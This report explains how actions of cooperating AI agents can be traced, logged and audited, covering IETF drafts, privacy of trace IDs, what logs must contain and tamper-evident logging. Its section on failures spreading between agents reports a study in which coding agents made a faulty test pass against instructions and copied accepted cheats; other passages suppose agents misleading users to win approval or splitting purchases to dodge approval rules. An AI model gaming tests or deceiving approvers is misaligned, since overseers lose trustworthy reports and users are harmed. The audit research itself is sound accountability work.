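Every request carries an audit context, either in its headers or inside the access token. The context identifies the acting agent and whom it is acting for. It also contains a trace ID, which stays the same for the whole job, and a parent ID, which points to the event that led to the request. No central system monitors the traffic. If a dispute arises, an auditor collects the records that share a trace ID and uses the parent IDs to put them in order.

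The draft treats the agent as untrusted, since its behaviour is what the auditor is examining. A service should therefore record each request as it arrived, not as the agent described it, and the agent's records should be kept in a store separate from the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow each agent's operator to run its own store and send copies of its records to the other side's store over the existing connection. This needs no outside company, but it relies more on each operator's honesty.

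The draft's sample records, which concern a calendar, show why an auditor needs to read records together. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar event for its user. At 10:01 it allows a second agent to send email until 10:30. At 10:02 the user approves a change that lets the first agent write to the calendar as well as read it. Each record looks fine by itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer them as separate illustrations, but all of them carry the same trace ID. An auditor who took them for one job would ask how the first agent could write to the calendar two minutes before the user allowed it, and where it got the authority over email that it gave the second agent.

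None of this is a standard yet. In May 2026 Kühlewind, with support from colleagues at Fraunhofer and Microsoft, asked the IETF for a public session on founding a working group. The request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), estimated attendance at 100. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason.

The subject of agents was not the obstacle, since three of the five such sessions on the programme of the IETF's July meeting in Vienna were about agents. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, participants in one of them strongly supported work on agent protocols and favoured forming a group, but did not support the proposed scope. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their draft two months after the refusal. Its field names are still placeholders, so companies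 that want to trace requests from one company to another have to agree on the details among themselves.

### Following "cheap" through the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz do not work through the records of their flight example. With invented details, they might look like this, all under one trace ID:

| Event | Who holds a record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | The user's app | "Find me a cheap flight to Lisbon on 12 May" |
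| Delegation | The user's agent | The agency's agent may buy one ticket before midnight |
| Request to the agency | The user's agent and the agency | "Lisbon, 12 May, one adult, lowest fare" |
| Order to the airline | The agency and the airline | "Lisbon, 12 May, one adult, best available seat" |
| Sale | The airline | One business-class seat, $900, no cancellation |

The auditor starts with the sale and works backwards. The airline sold a business-class seat, which is a reasonable response to the agency's order for the best available seat. But the request the agency received was for the lowest fare, which matches the user's instruction. The agency's agent therefore dropped the requirement for a low price, and the user should ask the agency for the refund. If the request to the agency had not mentioned price, the user's own agent would be at fault. If the order had specified the lowest fare,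 the airline would have to explain the sale.

A computer could not find where the request's meaning changed just by searching for the word "cheap", because that word disappears one step earlier, when the user's agent fairly rewrites it as "lowest fare". If the agent had written "under $1,000" instead, somebody would have to judge whether that still meant what the user wanted. The records show where the meaning changed but not why. The agency's agent may have misread the request, or the agency may have instructed it to favour expensive seats. The user can claim a refund either way, but a regulator would want to know which happened and would need the agency's internal records to find out.

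#### When one party keeps no record

If the agency keeps no records, the user's agent still has its copy of the request, and the airline still has the order it received. Together they show that the agency was asked for the "lowest fare" and ordered the "best available seat". The change can therefore be traced to the agency, even without the records that would have explained it.

This assumes that the agency passed on the trace ID, which a company that neglects its records may not do. Without the ID, the auditor would have to match the request to the order by other details. The passenger's name and travel date would be enough for a ticket, but an anonymous price enquiry might have no details to match.

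A missing record from the airline does more damage, because the agency then has the only copy of the order and a motive to produce one that reads "lowest fare" and blame the airline. The ticket proves what the airline sold but not what the agency ordered. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened at its boundary. The architecture also fails if all the operators collude.

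If the user's agent keeps no record, the agency can claim that nobody mentioned the price. The original instruction that the user typed into the app might help. The table lists the user's app and agent separately, but one company would probably run both, and could lose or alter both sets of records. A copy on the user's own device would be more independent, as would a delegation token in which the user had signed a price limit.

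When both the sender and the recipient record a message, one company usually can't hide it by withholding its record. If the sender also signs the message, the recipient can't invent a different version. Two neighbouring companies in the chain can still hide what passed between them if both withhold their records, but the companies on either side can show what went in and what came out.

### The privacy cost of a shared identifier

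Anyone who obtains the logs can use the trace ID as an auditor would, to follow the ticket back to the user's instruction. In their draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz write that the audit context shows companies further along the chain that they are part of a larger job, roughly how big it is and how its steps branch, and the name or pseudonym of everyone who took part earlier. The airline would learn which assistant and which agency the customer uses. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that companies already use the same kind of tracing data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it to look for targets.

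#### A fresh identifier for each task

Each task needs a new trace ID, so that this month's flight and last month's clinic appointment share no number. The user also needs a different pseudonym at each service. In the draft's sample action record, the trace ID appears next to a second identifier, "user-123", for the person on whose behalf the agent acts. If that identifier stayed the same, changing the trace ID would do almost nothing to prevent the records from being linked.

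Even with both changes, all the steps of one task remain linked, because the auditor needs to connect them. If someone asks an agent to arrange surgery abroad, the hospital, airline and hotel may all receive the same trace ID. Kühlewind and Birkholz also mention purchasing agents that run for weeks, and a single trace could cover that whole period. Splitting such jobs into shorter traces protects the user better, but an auditor might then miss a mistake that began in one part and caused harm in another.

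The draft suggests two refinements. In the first, each company would replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless value before a request leaves its systems, and keep its own record of what the value stands for. The airline would then know only that the order came from the agency. An auditor could still trace the chain by asking each company in turn what its value stands for, but could go no further if one of them had lost its record or refused to share it.

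The other refinement is to encrypt the trace ID so that only a particular auditor can read it. The airline stores the encrypted value but cannot use it. This works only if the encryption gives a different result each time. Otherwise the airline and the hotel would hold the same encrypted string and could use it to match their records. Anyone with the auditor's key can still link all the records they obtain, which the companies can no longer do.

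#### References instead of content

A record can also contain a hash instead of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different hash. The airline's record would show that an order arrived and give its hash, while the text stayed in a separate store under tighter control. In a dispute, the auditor asks for the text, computes its hash again and checks that it matches the one in the record.

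A hash alone doesn't hide a short, predictable text. As with scrambled email addresses, anyone could hash "economy" and "business" and see which one matches the record. The sender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeping the number secret. Somebody also has to keep the text. If the agency deletes it, the hash proves that the agency received something, but not that the text contained the words "lowest fare".

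#### Encryption between the endpoints

A2A requires encrypted connections in live use, which stops an internet provider from reading the messages. The agents in the chain can still read them, because each agent has to read a request to act on it. The user's agent could encrypt a passport number so that only the airline can open it, and the agency would pass it on unread. This is worth doing for data that the company in the middle does not need, but it cannot protect the price limit, because the agency needs that to choose a fare.

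#### What metadata still shows

Together, these measures would keep much of the content out of the records that circulate. The records would still show which companies exchanged requests, when, how often and in what quantity. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that registering even a bare hash with an outside log reveals that an interaction took place and when.

How much this reveals depends on who can see it. Jeong and colleagues inferred users' prompts from the timing and destinations of an agent's visits, but each prompt in their study sent the agent to dozens of sites. An airline that sees a single order learns much less. The remedies are most useful against companies further along the chain and anyone who steals their logs. They do little to restrain the deployer, which sees the complete pattern regardless of how trace IDs are handled.

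### Failures that spread between agents

In the flight case, one agent made one mistake, and the records of its two neighbours were enough to find it. Other failures involve many agents, each reacting to what it saw another do. Vaid studied how this happens with cheating on programming tasks in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026).

Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session in each round as one agent. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to satisfy a test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed, or by stopping to report the problem. It cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test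 required.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions in a shared file, where an automatic check had marked each one as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in all the OpenAI models in the study but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

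Agents often cheated even after the cheat had been rejected. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When an honest agent warned about the cheat, 20% of agents cheated if it carried no label, but 82% did if the system had accepted it. Kühlewind and Birkholz intend audits to take place after the event, which could explain how such cheating spread but would be too late to stop it.

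Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and nothing was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

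The model behind these agents rarely cheated when it worked alone, but an investigator who looked at only one of them might conclude that the model was faulty. To find the cause, the investigator would have to know what the agent had read beforehand, who had written it, and whether the system had accepted it. Searching for copied text would not be enough, because in the first experiment every cheating agent wrote its own code. Even honest behavior may trigger cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that had an empty file.

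Cheating spread through the same shared file that let agents build on each other's work. It might also spread through an audit store if working agents could read it, which is another reason to keep the store separate from them.

A new trace ID for each task would hide any misbehaviour that passed from one task to the next. In Vaid's experiments, the spread was mostly confined to a single conversation, so an ID that lasted for one conversation would have been enough to follow most of the cheating without linking everything the agents ever did. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

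This is only indirect evidence about agents that book flights or negotiate contracts. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents did not belong to separate companies with separate logs. Vaid leaves open the possibility that agents with a lasting shared memory would carry the habit further.

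## What an activity log has to contain

A shared trace identifier lets an auditor put the records of a task in order, but this only helps if the records include the disputed fact. In the flight case, the auditor needs the price requirement from each message. These requirements could be missing from a log with thousands of entries, yet they would settle the dispute even if the log held little else. How much a log should contain therefore depends on the questions auditors need to answer with it.

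### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues imagine a company whose agent looks up customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company can find out what happened, and who was responsible, only if it meets five conditions. Each has two measures:

| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
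|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What did the agent do? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary details kept for each |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what circumstances? | Share of the run's phases in the log; total length of the missing phases |
| Checkable policies | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the log can decide; delay before a violation becomes detectable |
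| Attributable responsibility | Who was behind it? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task; average length of the chain recovered |
| Intact evidence | Is the log trustworthy? | Strength of protection against changes, on a four-level scale; time needed to verify it |

The measures are paired because one alone can mislead. A log that records every database query, but not what the agent asked for or received, gets a perfect score for the share of actions recorded and is still nearly worthless. Likewise, a log that covers 90% of the phases may be missing anywhere from one step to a thousand.

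A log should cover the agent's whole run, but this is easy to neglect. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first version of the email, the agent rewrote it, and an employee approved the second version. If the log contains only the query and the final email, the auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or an attempt to get round the check. Gaps are also ambiguous, since a missing approval may mean that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but regard this as an open problem.

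They also leave each organisation to decide what score is good enough, and have not yet fully audited a real system using all five conditions.

### Why one missing field matters

For the third condition, Nian and colleagues consider only rules that a computer can check against recorded facts, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". Each check has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. According to their Proposition 1, if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log holds.

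By definition, a log can decide a rule only if the relevant records together contain every field the rule needs. If a needed field is in none of those records, the log therefore cannot decide the rule.

Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it follows mostly from the definition. The definition is also a little too strict. For example, a rule might require the user's approval for purchases above 200 euros. If the log has no approval field, the definition makes the rule undecidable for every purchase, yet a purchase of 50 euros complies. The missing field matters only when the answer depends on it, as it does for every purchase above 200 euros. Those are the purchases the rule is about, so the practical lesson holds. Later analysis also can't restore a missing field that left no trace.

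To protect privacy, a deployer can leave out any field that no rule depends on, without losing the ability to check any rule. The deployer can therefore start by listing the rules and disputes the log is needed to settle, then work out which fields they require and record only those.

Somebody has to anticipate the questions a log will need to answer, which is a valid reason to record more than today's rules require. But almost any detail could matter to some future question, so taken to its extreme, this reasoning would justify storing every message that every agent sends. A deployer can limit what it records by asking which disputes are likely, as insurers and consumer lawyers already do.

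### A log for one rule

To check the 200-euro rule, an auditor needs four facts about each purchase: the amount, a reference to the approval, the time and the acting agent. Some invented entries show how this works:

| Time | Agent | Amount | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A7 | €140 | None | Complied |
| 10:15 | A7 | €320 | No. 51 | Complied, if approval 51 is valid |
| 11:40 | A7 | €260 | None | Violated |
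| 12:05 | A7 | Not recorded | None | Undecidable |

The amount determines whether the rule applies, the time shows whether the approval came first, and the agent's identifier shows whether the approval was meant for this agent. The auditor doesn't need the conversation, where the user may have explained who the present was for or why money was tight.

The approval reference has to point to a record that the agent could not have written itself. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent sent one email to a press address after someone clicked a confirmation in its chat window. The agent logged the click, but the separate server that issues permissions had issued none for that email. The firm's policy required a permission from that server, so the paper counts the email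 as a violation. Another email passed because three separately written records agreed: the agent's log, the server's permission for that recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway's record of the delivery.

Approval 51 should similarly include the seller and the price. Otherwise the agent could use an approval for a €320 train ticket to buy €320 headphones. Four fields are therefore enough for the purchase record only if the approval record contains a few more.

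A single purchase made without asking disproves the claim that the agent always asked for approval. Supporting the claim is harder because the auditor has to know that no purchase is missing from the log, and the log alone cannot show this. Zhao proposes comparing the log with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. For purchases made with one card, that record could be the card statement, which the user already has.

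The log could record even less, such as only whether each purchase was above 200 euros, but the auditor would then have to trust whoever made the comparison. It could also omit small purchases, but then the auditor couldn't tell whether a missing entry was a small purchase or a large one that somebody left out. Even with only the four fields, several years of amounts and times reveal a good deal about how a person lives.

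#### Questions this log cannot answer

The log's most serious omission is whether the agent misled the user to get the approval. If the agent falsely said that the ticket was refundable, or that there was nothing cheaper, the log would still show a valid approval. According to Zhao, even complete records can't show what an approver understood. Keeping the exact text of the approval screen would help in some cases. If that text said "refundable" and the ticket wasn't, the user could prove it without producing the whole conversation. But to prove that the agent made a false statement earlier in the conversation, the user would need their own copy of it.

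The log also can't show whether two purchases of €150 were separate presents or one €300 order that the agent split to avoid asking for approval. It can't show whether the agent chose a seller because of a hidden commission, or whether the goods arrived.

A short list of fields is not enough to check some rules. One example from Nian and colleagues is that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. To check this, a person or a program has to read what the agent wrote. Nian and colleagues leave open how much of that judgement a computer could make from a log.

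### How much the proposed formats keep

Two drafts submitted to the IETF in 2026, neither of them a standard yet, take nearly opposite approaches. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and replaces them with hashes. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a record complete enough to replay the whole session. (Birkholz is also the co-author of the tracing draft with Kühlewind.)

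| Content | Agent Audit Trail | Verifiable Agent Conversation Records |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Optional hash | Full text |
| What the agent sends to a tool | Hash | Full content |
| What the tool returns | Hash | Full content |
| Agent's reasoning | Optional hash | Full text or an encrypted version, if available |
| Time of each event | Required | Optional |
| Who acted | Agent's identifier and version | Model and its provider |
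| User's approval | No required field | No required field |

The right-hand column describes the February version. Birkholz and colleagues published a new one in August, which still captures messages, tool calls and reasoning.

Sharif illustrates the format with a payment of £500, which produces six records in just over a second. They show which agent acted, which model it used, that a check against sanctions lists found no match, the amount, and that the payment succeeded. The payment instructions appear only as a hash. The records contain a modest amount of personal data, but they would not show whether the 200-euro rule was followed. The word "approve" in one record describes the agent's decision, not the user's. The format has entries for passing a decision to a person and for a person overriding the agent, but a company could comply with it fully without recording an approval or the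 amount, which is in an optional field.

The August version of Sharif's draft adds a requirement that every record state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. This is useful for this kind of rule because a record written beforehand, unlike one written afterwards, can show that a check took place before the money moved.

For the same rule, Birkholz and colleagues' format records more than necessary and may still omit the time. It requires the full input of every tool call, so the log of a purchase would contain the whole order, perhaps with the delivery address. The design makes more sense for programming agents, because an engineer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file may well have to replay the session. The format has special fields for these agents, such as the working directory and the version of the code. Even there, Birkholz and colleagues warn that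 tool inputs can contain passwords and private files, and they recommend automatic redaction and an option to record only some types of entry.

Hashes give less protection than Sharif suggests. The draft calls a hash impossible to reverse, but it prescribes a plain hash, without the secret random number that protects predictable text from guessing. The amount and currency of the sample payment are readable, so a person who knew the format of the instructions could hash a version for each likely recipient and look for a match. When someone asks a company to erase their data, the draft has the company replace the record with a stub that keeps the time and any hash of the full content. The stub proves that the content existed, but it can also confirm a correct guess about what the content was.

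A log can also contain too little. AIMS, a draft from an IETF working group on permissions for agents, lists seven minimum fields for audit records. Zhao points out that they include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. The price of a purchase is another such detail. A log with only the seven fields would reveal little about the user, but it could not show whether a purchase cost more than 200 euros.

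### Whether to keep an agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and whether to store this text is the most contested question about what logs should contain. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, scientists, companies and government institutes from 13 countries issued guidance advising developers to log an agent's reasoning as well as its inputs, tool calls, outputs and results. Reasoning here means how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it found influenced its decisions. They also recommend that users be able to inspect what the agent did for them, that deployers adapt the logging to the setting and protect the logs, and that whoever runs the software coordinating several agents keep the agents' records consistent.

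In the flight case, the messages alone cannot show whether the agency's agent misread the request or was seeking a commission, but its reasoning might. Reasoning is also useful when nobody knows what went wrong, because an investigator doesn't yet know which fields are relevant. Birkholz and colleagues cite payment card industry guidance that companies should, where possible, log enough to audit the prompts and the reasoning process.

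The main objection to logging an agent's reasoning is that it can contain conclusions about users that they never stated. An agent that books a clinic appointment may note that its user is probably pregnant. Birkholz and colleagues warn about such inferences, including those about health and political opinions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the fields an effective log should capture, but adds that a complete log may combine the full task, the intermediate reasoning and retrieved personal data, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

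Birkholz and colleagues note that an agent's visible reasoning can also differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. A passage about a commission would therefore be strong evidence against the agency, but the absence of one would not clear the agency. Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning, so an auditor can read it only if the provider cooperates.

On balance, an agent's reasoning doesn't belong in the standard audit record. It isn't needed to check the 200-euro rule, and it is probably the most intrusive part of the log. But deleting it immediately would leave investigators with little evidence after an unexplained failure. A deployer could store it separately for a short time and keep it longer only if someone complains, although it would already be gone if the harm were discovered after that period.

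Redaction is another compromise. Slides for the IETF's July meeting describe removing one reasoning entry that contains personal data and keeping the rest of the record. A related IETF draft would place Birkholz and colleagues' records in a container that already has methods for redaction and for stating the lawful basis for holding the data. Somebody still has to find the sensitive entry, because a remark about a probable pregnancy, for example, isn't labeled as sensitive.

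*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests giving each group a different view of the records. Developers could see detailed steps and errors, while auditors would see which policy versions and permissions were in force. A person affected by an action would see only that action, the stated basis for it, the responsible provider and how to seek a remedy. This limits what most people can read, but the deployer still holds the full records.

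### How well existing systems meet the conditions

Nian and colleagues ran their scanner, Agent Audit, on the source code of six open-source projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from a language model without checking it.

These findings are about security, not logs. Nian and colleagues argue that the two are connected, because a system that doesn't check its tools' inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records of what the tools did. This is plausible, but the security of a project's tools doesn't establish whether it keeps a careful log, or any log at all. For instance, the figure of 617 doesn't show whether any of the six projects records approvals.

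Nian and colleagues call the result a lower bound, but false positives may have inflated it. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, it produced 680 findings, and an automatic review classed 615 as likely false positives. Most of these concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose, so the rate may not carry over to the other projects. The six projects include research software, such as a benchmark and a simulation of human behaviour, and the scan covered no commercial systems.

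None of the earlier proposals and tools they reviewed met all five conditions, and only two protected their records against undetected changes.

### Attributing text when the log is missing

A log may be lost, or one agent's output may be pasted into a report without any record of its origin. Nian and colleagues describe a method that can recover part of the missing information from the text. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token (a word or part of a word). The method uses a secret key for each agent to nudge these choices, which leaves a faint statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with the keys can later test each stretch of text for these patterns and mark where the writing changes from one agent's to another's.

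In tests with four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages, with a similarity score of 0.91–0.95 out of 1. In a harsher test with every explicit identifier removed, it scored only 22–24% on attribution to agents, compared with 0–4% for other methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17–25% of the time. The measure is probably stricter than a simple count of correct guesses, because the other methods scored well below chance, but the result is still weak.

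The method works only if the deployer installed it before the text was written and somebody kept the keys. The tests covered accidental damage, such as redaction and shuffled passages, but not someone rewriting the text to remove the pattern. The method recovers the order of passages in the final text, but not which agents communicated with each other, and it cannot show whether anyone broke a rule.

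This method would help little with the flight or the 200-euro purchase. A phrase as short as "best available seat" is unlikely to hold enough of a statistical pattern, and a payment contains no prose. It would also reduce privacy, because every long email an agent writes would carry a hidden mark that anyone with the keys could trace to that agent, and perhaps to its user.

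## Making logs that cannot be quietly changed

Suppose the booking agency did log its order to the airline for the "best available seat". After the customer complains, an employee could change the entry to "lowest fare", and an ordinary database might show no sign of it. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such changes, though it does not prevent them. The methods are well understood and use few resources. However, they protect false entries as well as true ones, and they work only if somebody other than the log's operator keeps a small piece of evidence.

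### Hashes and signatures

A hash function, written H, turns a record's text into a short fingerprint that can stand in for it. The common function SHA-256 returns 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so in practice a changed record will not match its original hash. But a hash does not show who wrote the record, and an agency that changes an entry can hash the new version and replace the old hash.

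A digital signature on a record shows who wrote it. If the agency signs the order and the airline keeps the signed copy, the agency can't plausibly deny having sent it. But the agency can still replace an entry that only it holds and sign the new version, and signatures on separate records don't show that one of them is missing.

### A chain of entries

A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the earlier ones:

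h_i = H(h_{i-1}, record_i)

The chain begins with an agreed value *h*₀. Suppose the first three records are purchases of €140, €320 and €260. If the operator later changes €320 to €190, record 2 no longer produces the stored *h*₂. Replacing *h*₂ to match makes the stored *h*₃ wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

But the hash function is public, so the operator can recalculate every later hash and produce a chain with no visible fault. An auditor can detect this only if somebody outside the operator's control kept the original *h*₃. With that 32-byte value, the auditor can check all three records for changes.

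The chain is weakest at its end, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain if the operator deletes the last few. When Nguyen and Husain tested the log in their Agent Trust Infrastructure, it exposed altered fields and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) is therefore too optimistic in saying that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has shortened it. An outside copy of the latest hash and the number of entries would let the auditor detect these deletions.

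A chain also fixes the order of its entries. If an approval is entry 4 and the purchase is entry 5, the operator recorded the approval first. The chain does not show that the clock times in the entries are correct.

### Proving one entry without showing the others

To check the first of 1,048,576 records against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate over a million steps and needs data from every record. This is slow, and it may expose other people's purchases. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. For four records with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

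root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the operator supplies *d* and H(*a*, *b*). The auditor calculates *c* from the record, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(*a*, *b*), and compares the final hash with the root. The two supplied values form an inclusion proof, which contains only hashes of the other records.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

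A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. If the log grows from four records to eight, the new root is:

new root = H(old root, root of the four new records)

The operator supplies the second of these values, and anyone who kept the old root can do the calculation. If the operator had altered record 2 in the meantime, the result would not match. Logs of other sizes may need several hashes, but the number grows as slowly as it does for inclusion proofs.

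### Letting outsiders watch the log

Both proofs depend on a root that the operator can't revise. In a transparency log, the operator regularly signs and publishes the log's size and root. Independent parties keep these values and check that each new version extends the last.

The best-known precedent is Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013. Browsers rely on certificates to recognise websites, and a careless or dishonest certificate authority could issue one for a bank's website to an impostor. Authorities now submit certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for any that it never requested. This works partly because certificates are public anyway. Nobody should be able to browse a log of people's travel bookings, so it needs to be possible to check that an agent log hasn't been changed without reading its entries.

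In June 2026 the IETF published a general design for transparency logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe the procedure, which would work like this for the agency's order:

1. The agency signs a statement containing the order or only its hash.
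2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its published rules for accepting statements.
3. The service adds the statement to its log.
4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check later without contacting the service.

The standard uses software supply chains as its example, but its format can carry other kinds of statement. Kühlewind and Birkholz choose it for agent audit records and want operators to register important records before sending them outside their systems, or as soon as the network allows. A receipt shows that a record existed by the time of registration, so the agency could not invent one after the complaint and backdate it.

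*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) applies the same design to events such as the creation, suspension and revocation of an agent's identity. The platform that issued the identity signs the entries, so, as Hood argues, the agent can't forge its own history. But the platform also runs the log and may itself be under suspicion. The May draft would let outside witnesses countersign the roots, but it leaves the procedure to a later version.

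### Publishing a commitment instead of a record

The agency and the airline can keep the content of the order and publish only a commitment, a short value that fixes the content without revealing it. A bare hash is a poor commitment if the content is easy to guess. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so an ordinary laptop can hash them all in about a second and find the match.

The remedy is a salt, the secret random number that makes such guessing impractical:

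commitment = H(salt, record)

With a secret 128-bit salt, an attacker would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each possible code. To open the commitment in a dispute, the agency gives the auditor the record and the salt, and the auditor repeats the calculation. The agency can't substitute another record, because it would need to find a second input with the same hash.

Each record needs its own salt. If the agency used one salt for every record, two identical orders would have identical commitments, and an auditor who received the salt for one order could test guesses about all the others.

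Nguyen and Husain store hashes of what an agent sends to its tools. They say this lets people check the log without seeing sensitive content. They do not describe adding a salt, which is a random value included before hashing. Without one, an attacker with the log from their simulated universities could hash a likely request for each name on a student list, then look for matches in the log to find out whose records an agent had read.

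### Erasing data from a log that keeps everything

European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, but removing an entry breaks a tamper-evident log. The usual solution is to store the content and salt outside the log and delete both on request. The commitment stays in the log, so the proofs for other records still work. The log then shows only that the deleted record existed, so users who request erasure during a dispute may destroy their own evidence.

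It is less clear whether the remaining 32 bytes are still personal data. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, discusses similar cases. The guidelines strongly discourage putting readable personal data on a blockchain and describe commitments as one way to keep it elsewhere. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), salted hashes remain personal data under the guidelines, but a "perfectly hiding" commitment becomes useless once the operator has deleted the data and the secret value needed to open it.

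The difference is mathematical. With a 128-bit salt and a short record, usually only one plausible record fits a given hash, so a computer with unlimited power could find it. No real computer can, but a permanent log also has to withstand future attacks. With a perfectly hiding commitment, every possible record fits. One example is the Pedersen commitment:

*C* = *g*^record × *h*^salt

Here *g* and *h* are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. For any record there is a salt that gives the same *C*, so once the real salt is gone, *C* is as consistent with a price of €320 as with €900. However, the guarantee against cheating is weaker, because only the difficulty of a mathematical problem stops the operator from opening the commitment to a different record, and a large quantum computer could solve that problem.

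Whether a commitment is personal data also depends on who holds it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the EDPB's new approach, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. If the agency deletes the order and salt but the airline keeps copies, the airline can still connect the commitment to the passenger, but a log operator without access to those copies probably can't.

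The rest of a log entry can also contain personal data, which for the EDPB includes a random-looking identifier if someone could realistically trace it to a person. heise's *Right to erasure* reports that the 2025 draft of the EDPB's blockchain guidelines required operators to delete any outside information that would allow indirect identification. The final version changed little, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. A log entry should therefore contain only the commitment, with the time and any identifiers inside the commitment.

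If every holder has deleted the content and the salt, and the entry has no other identifying fields, the remainder is probably no longer personal data, but this method does not guarantee compliance. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) said that requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant misread its guidelines. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that the draft guidelines might require the deletion of an entire blockchain. A deployer with its own log can handle deletion more easily by starting a new log every month and deleting each one when its retention period ends.

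### Designs and measurements from 2026

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public blockchain. The recorder encrypts the content of each event and stores it separately. Every 100 events, it builds a tree and publishes a value that fixes that tree and all the earlier ones, a step called anchoring. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions and measured how often each layer of protection exposed the change:

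| Change to the log | Hash chain | Merkle trees added | Anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the final event because there is no later event to check it against. The chain's other results must come from attacks that left the later hashes unchanged, since a chain with recalculated hashes would have passed the check.

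The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These are totals, although Bindschaedler and colleagues describe them as added overhead. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Every hundredth event took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare and sign the value for publication. Adding an entry to Nguyen and Husain's simpler signed chain took about 24 microseconds, and none of these delays would noticeably slow an agent.

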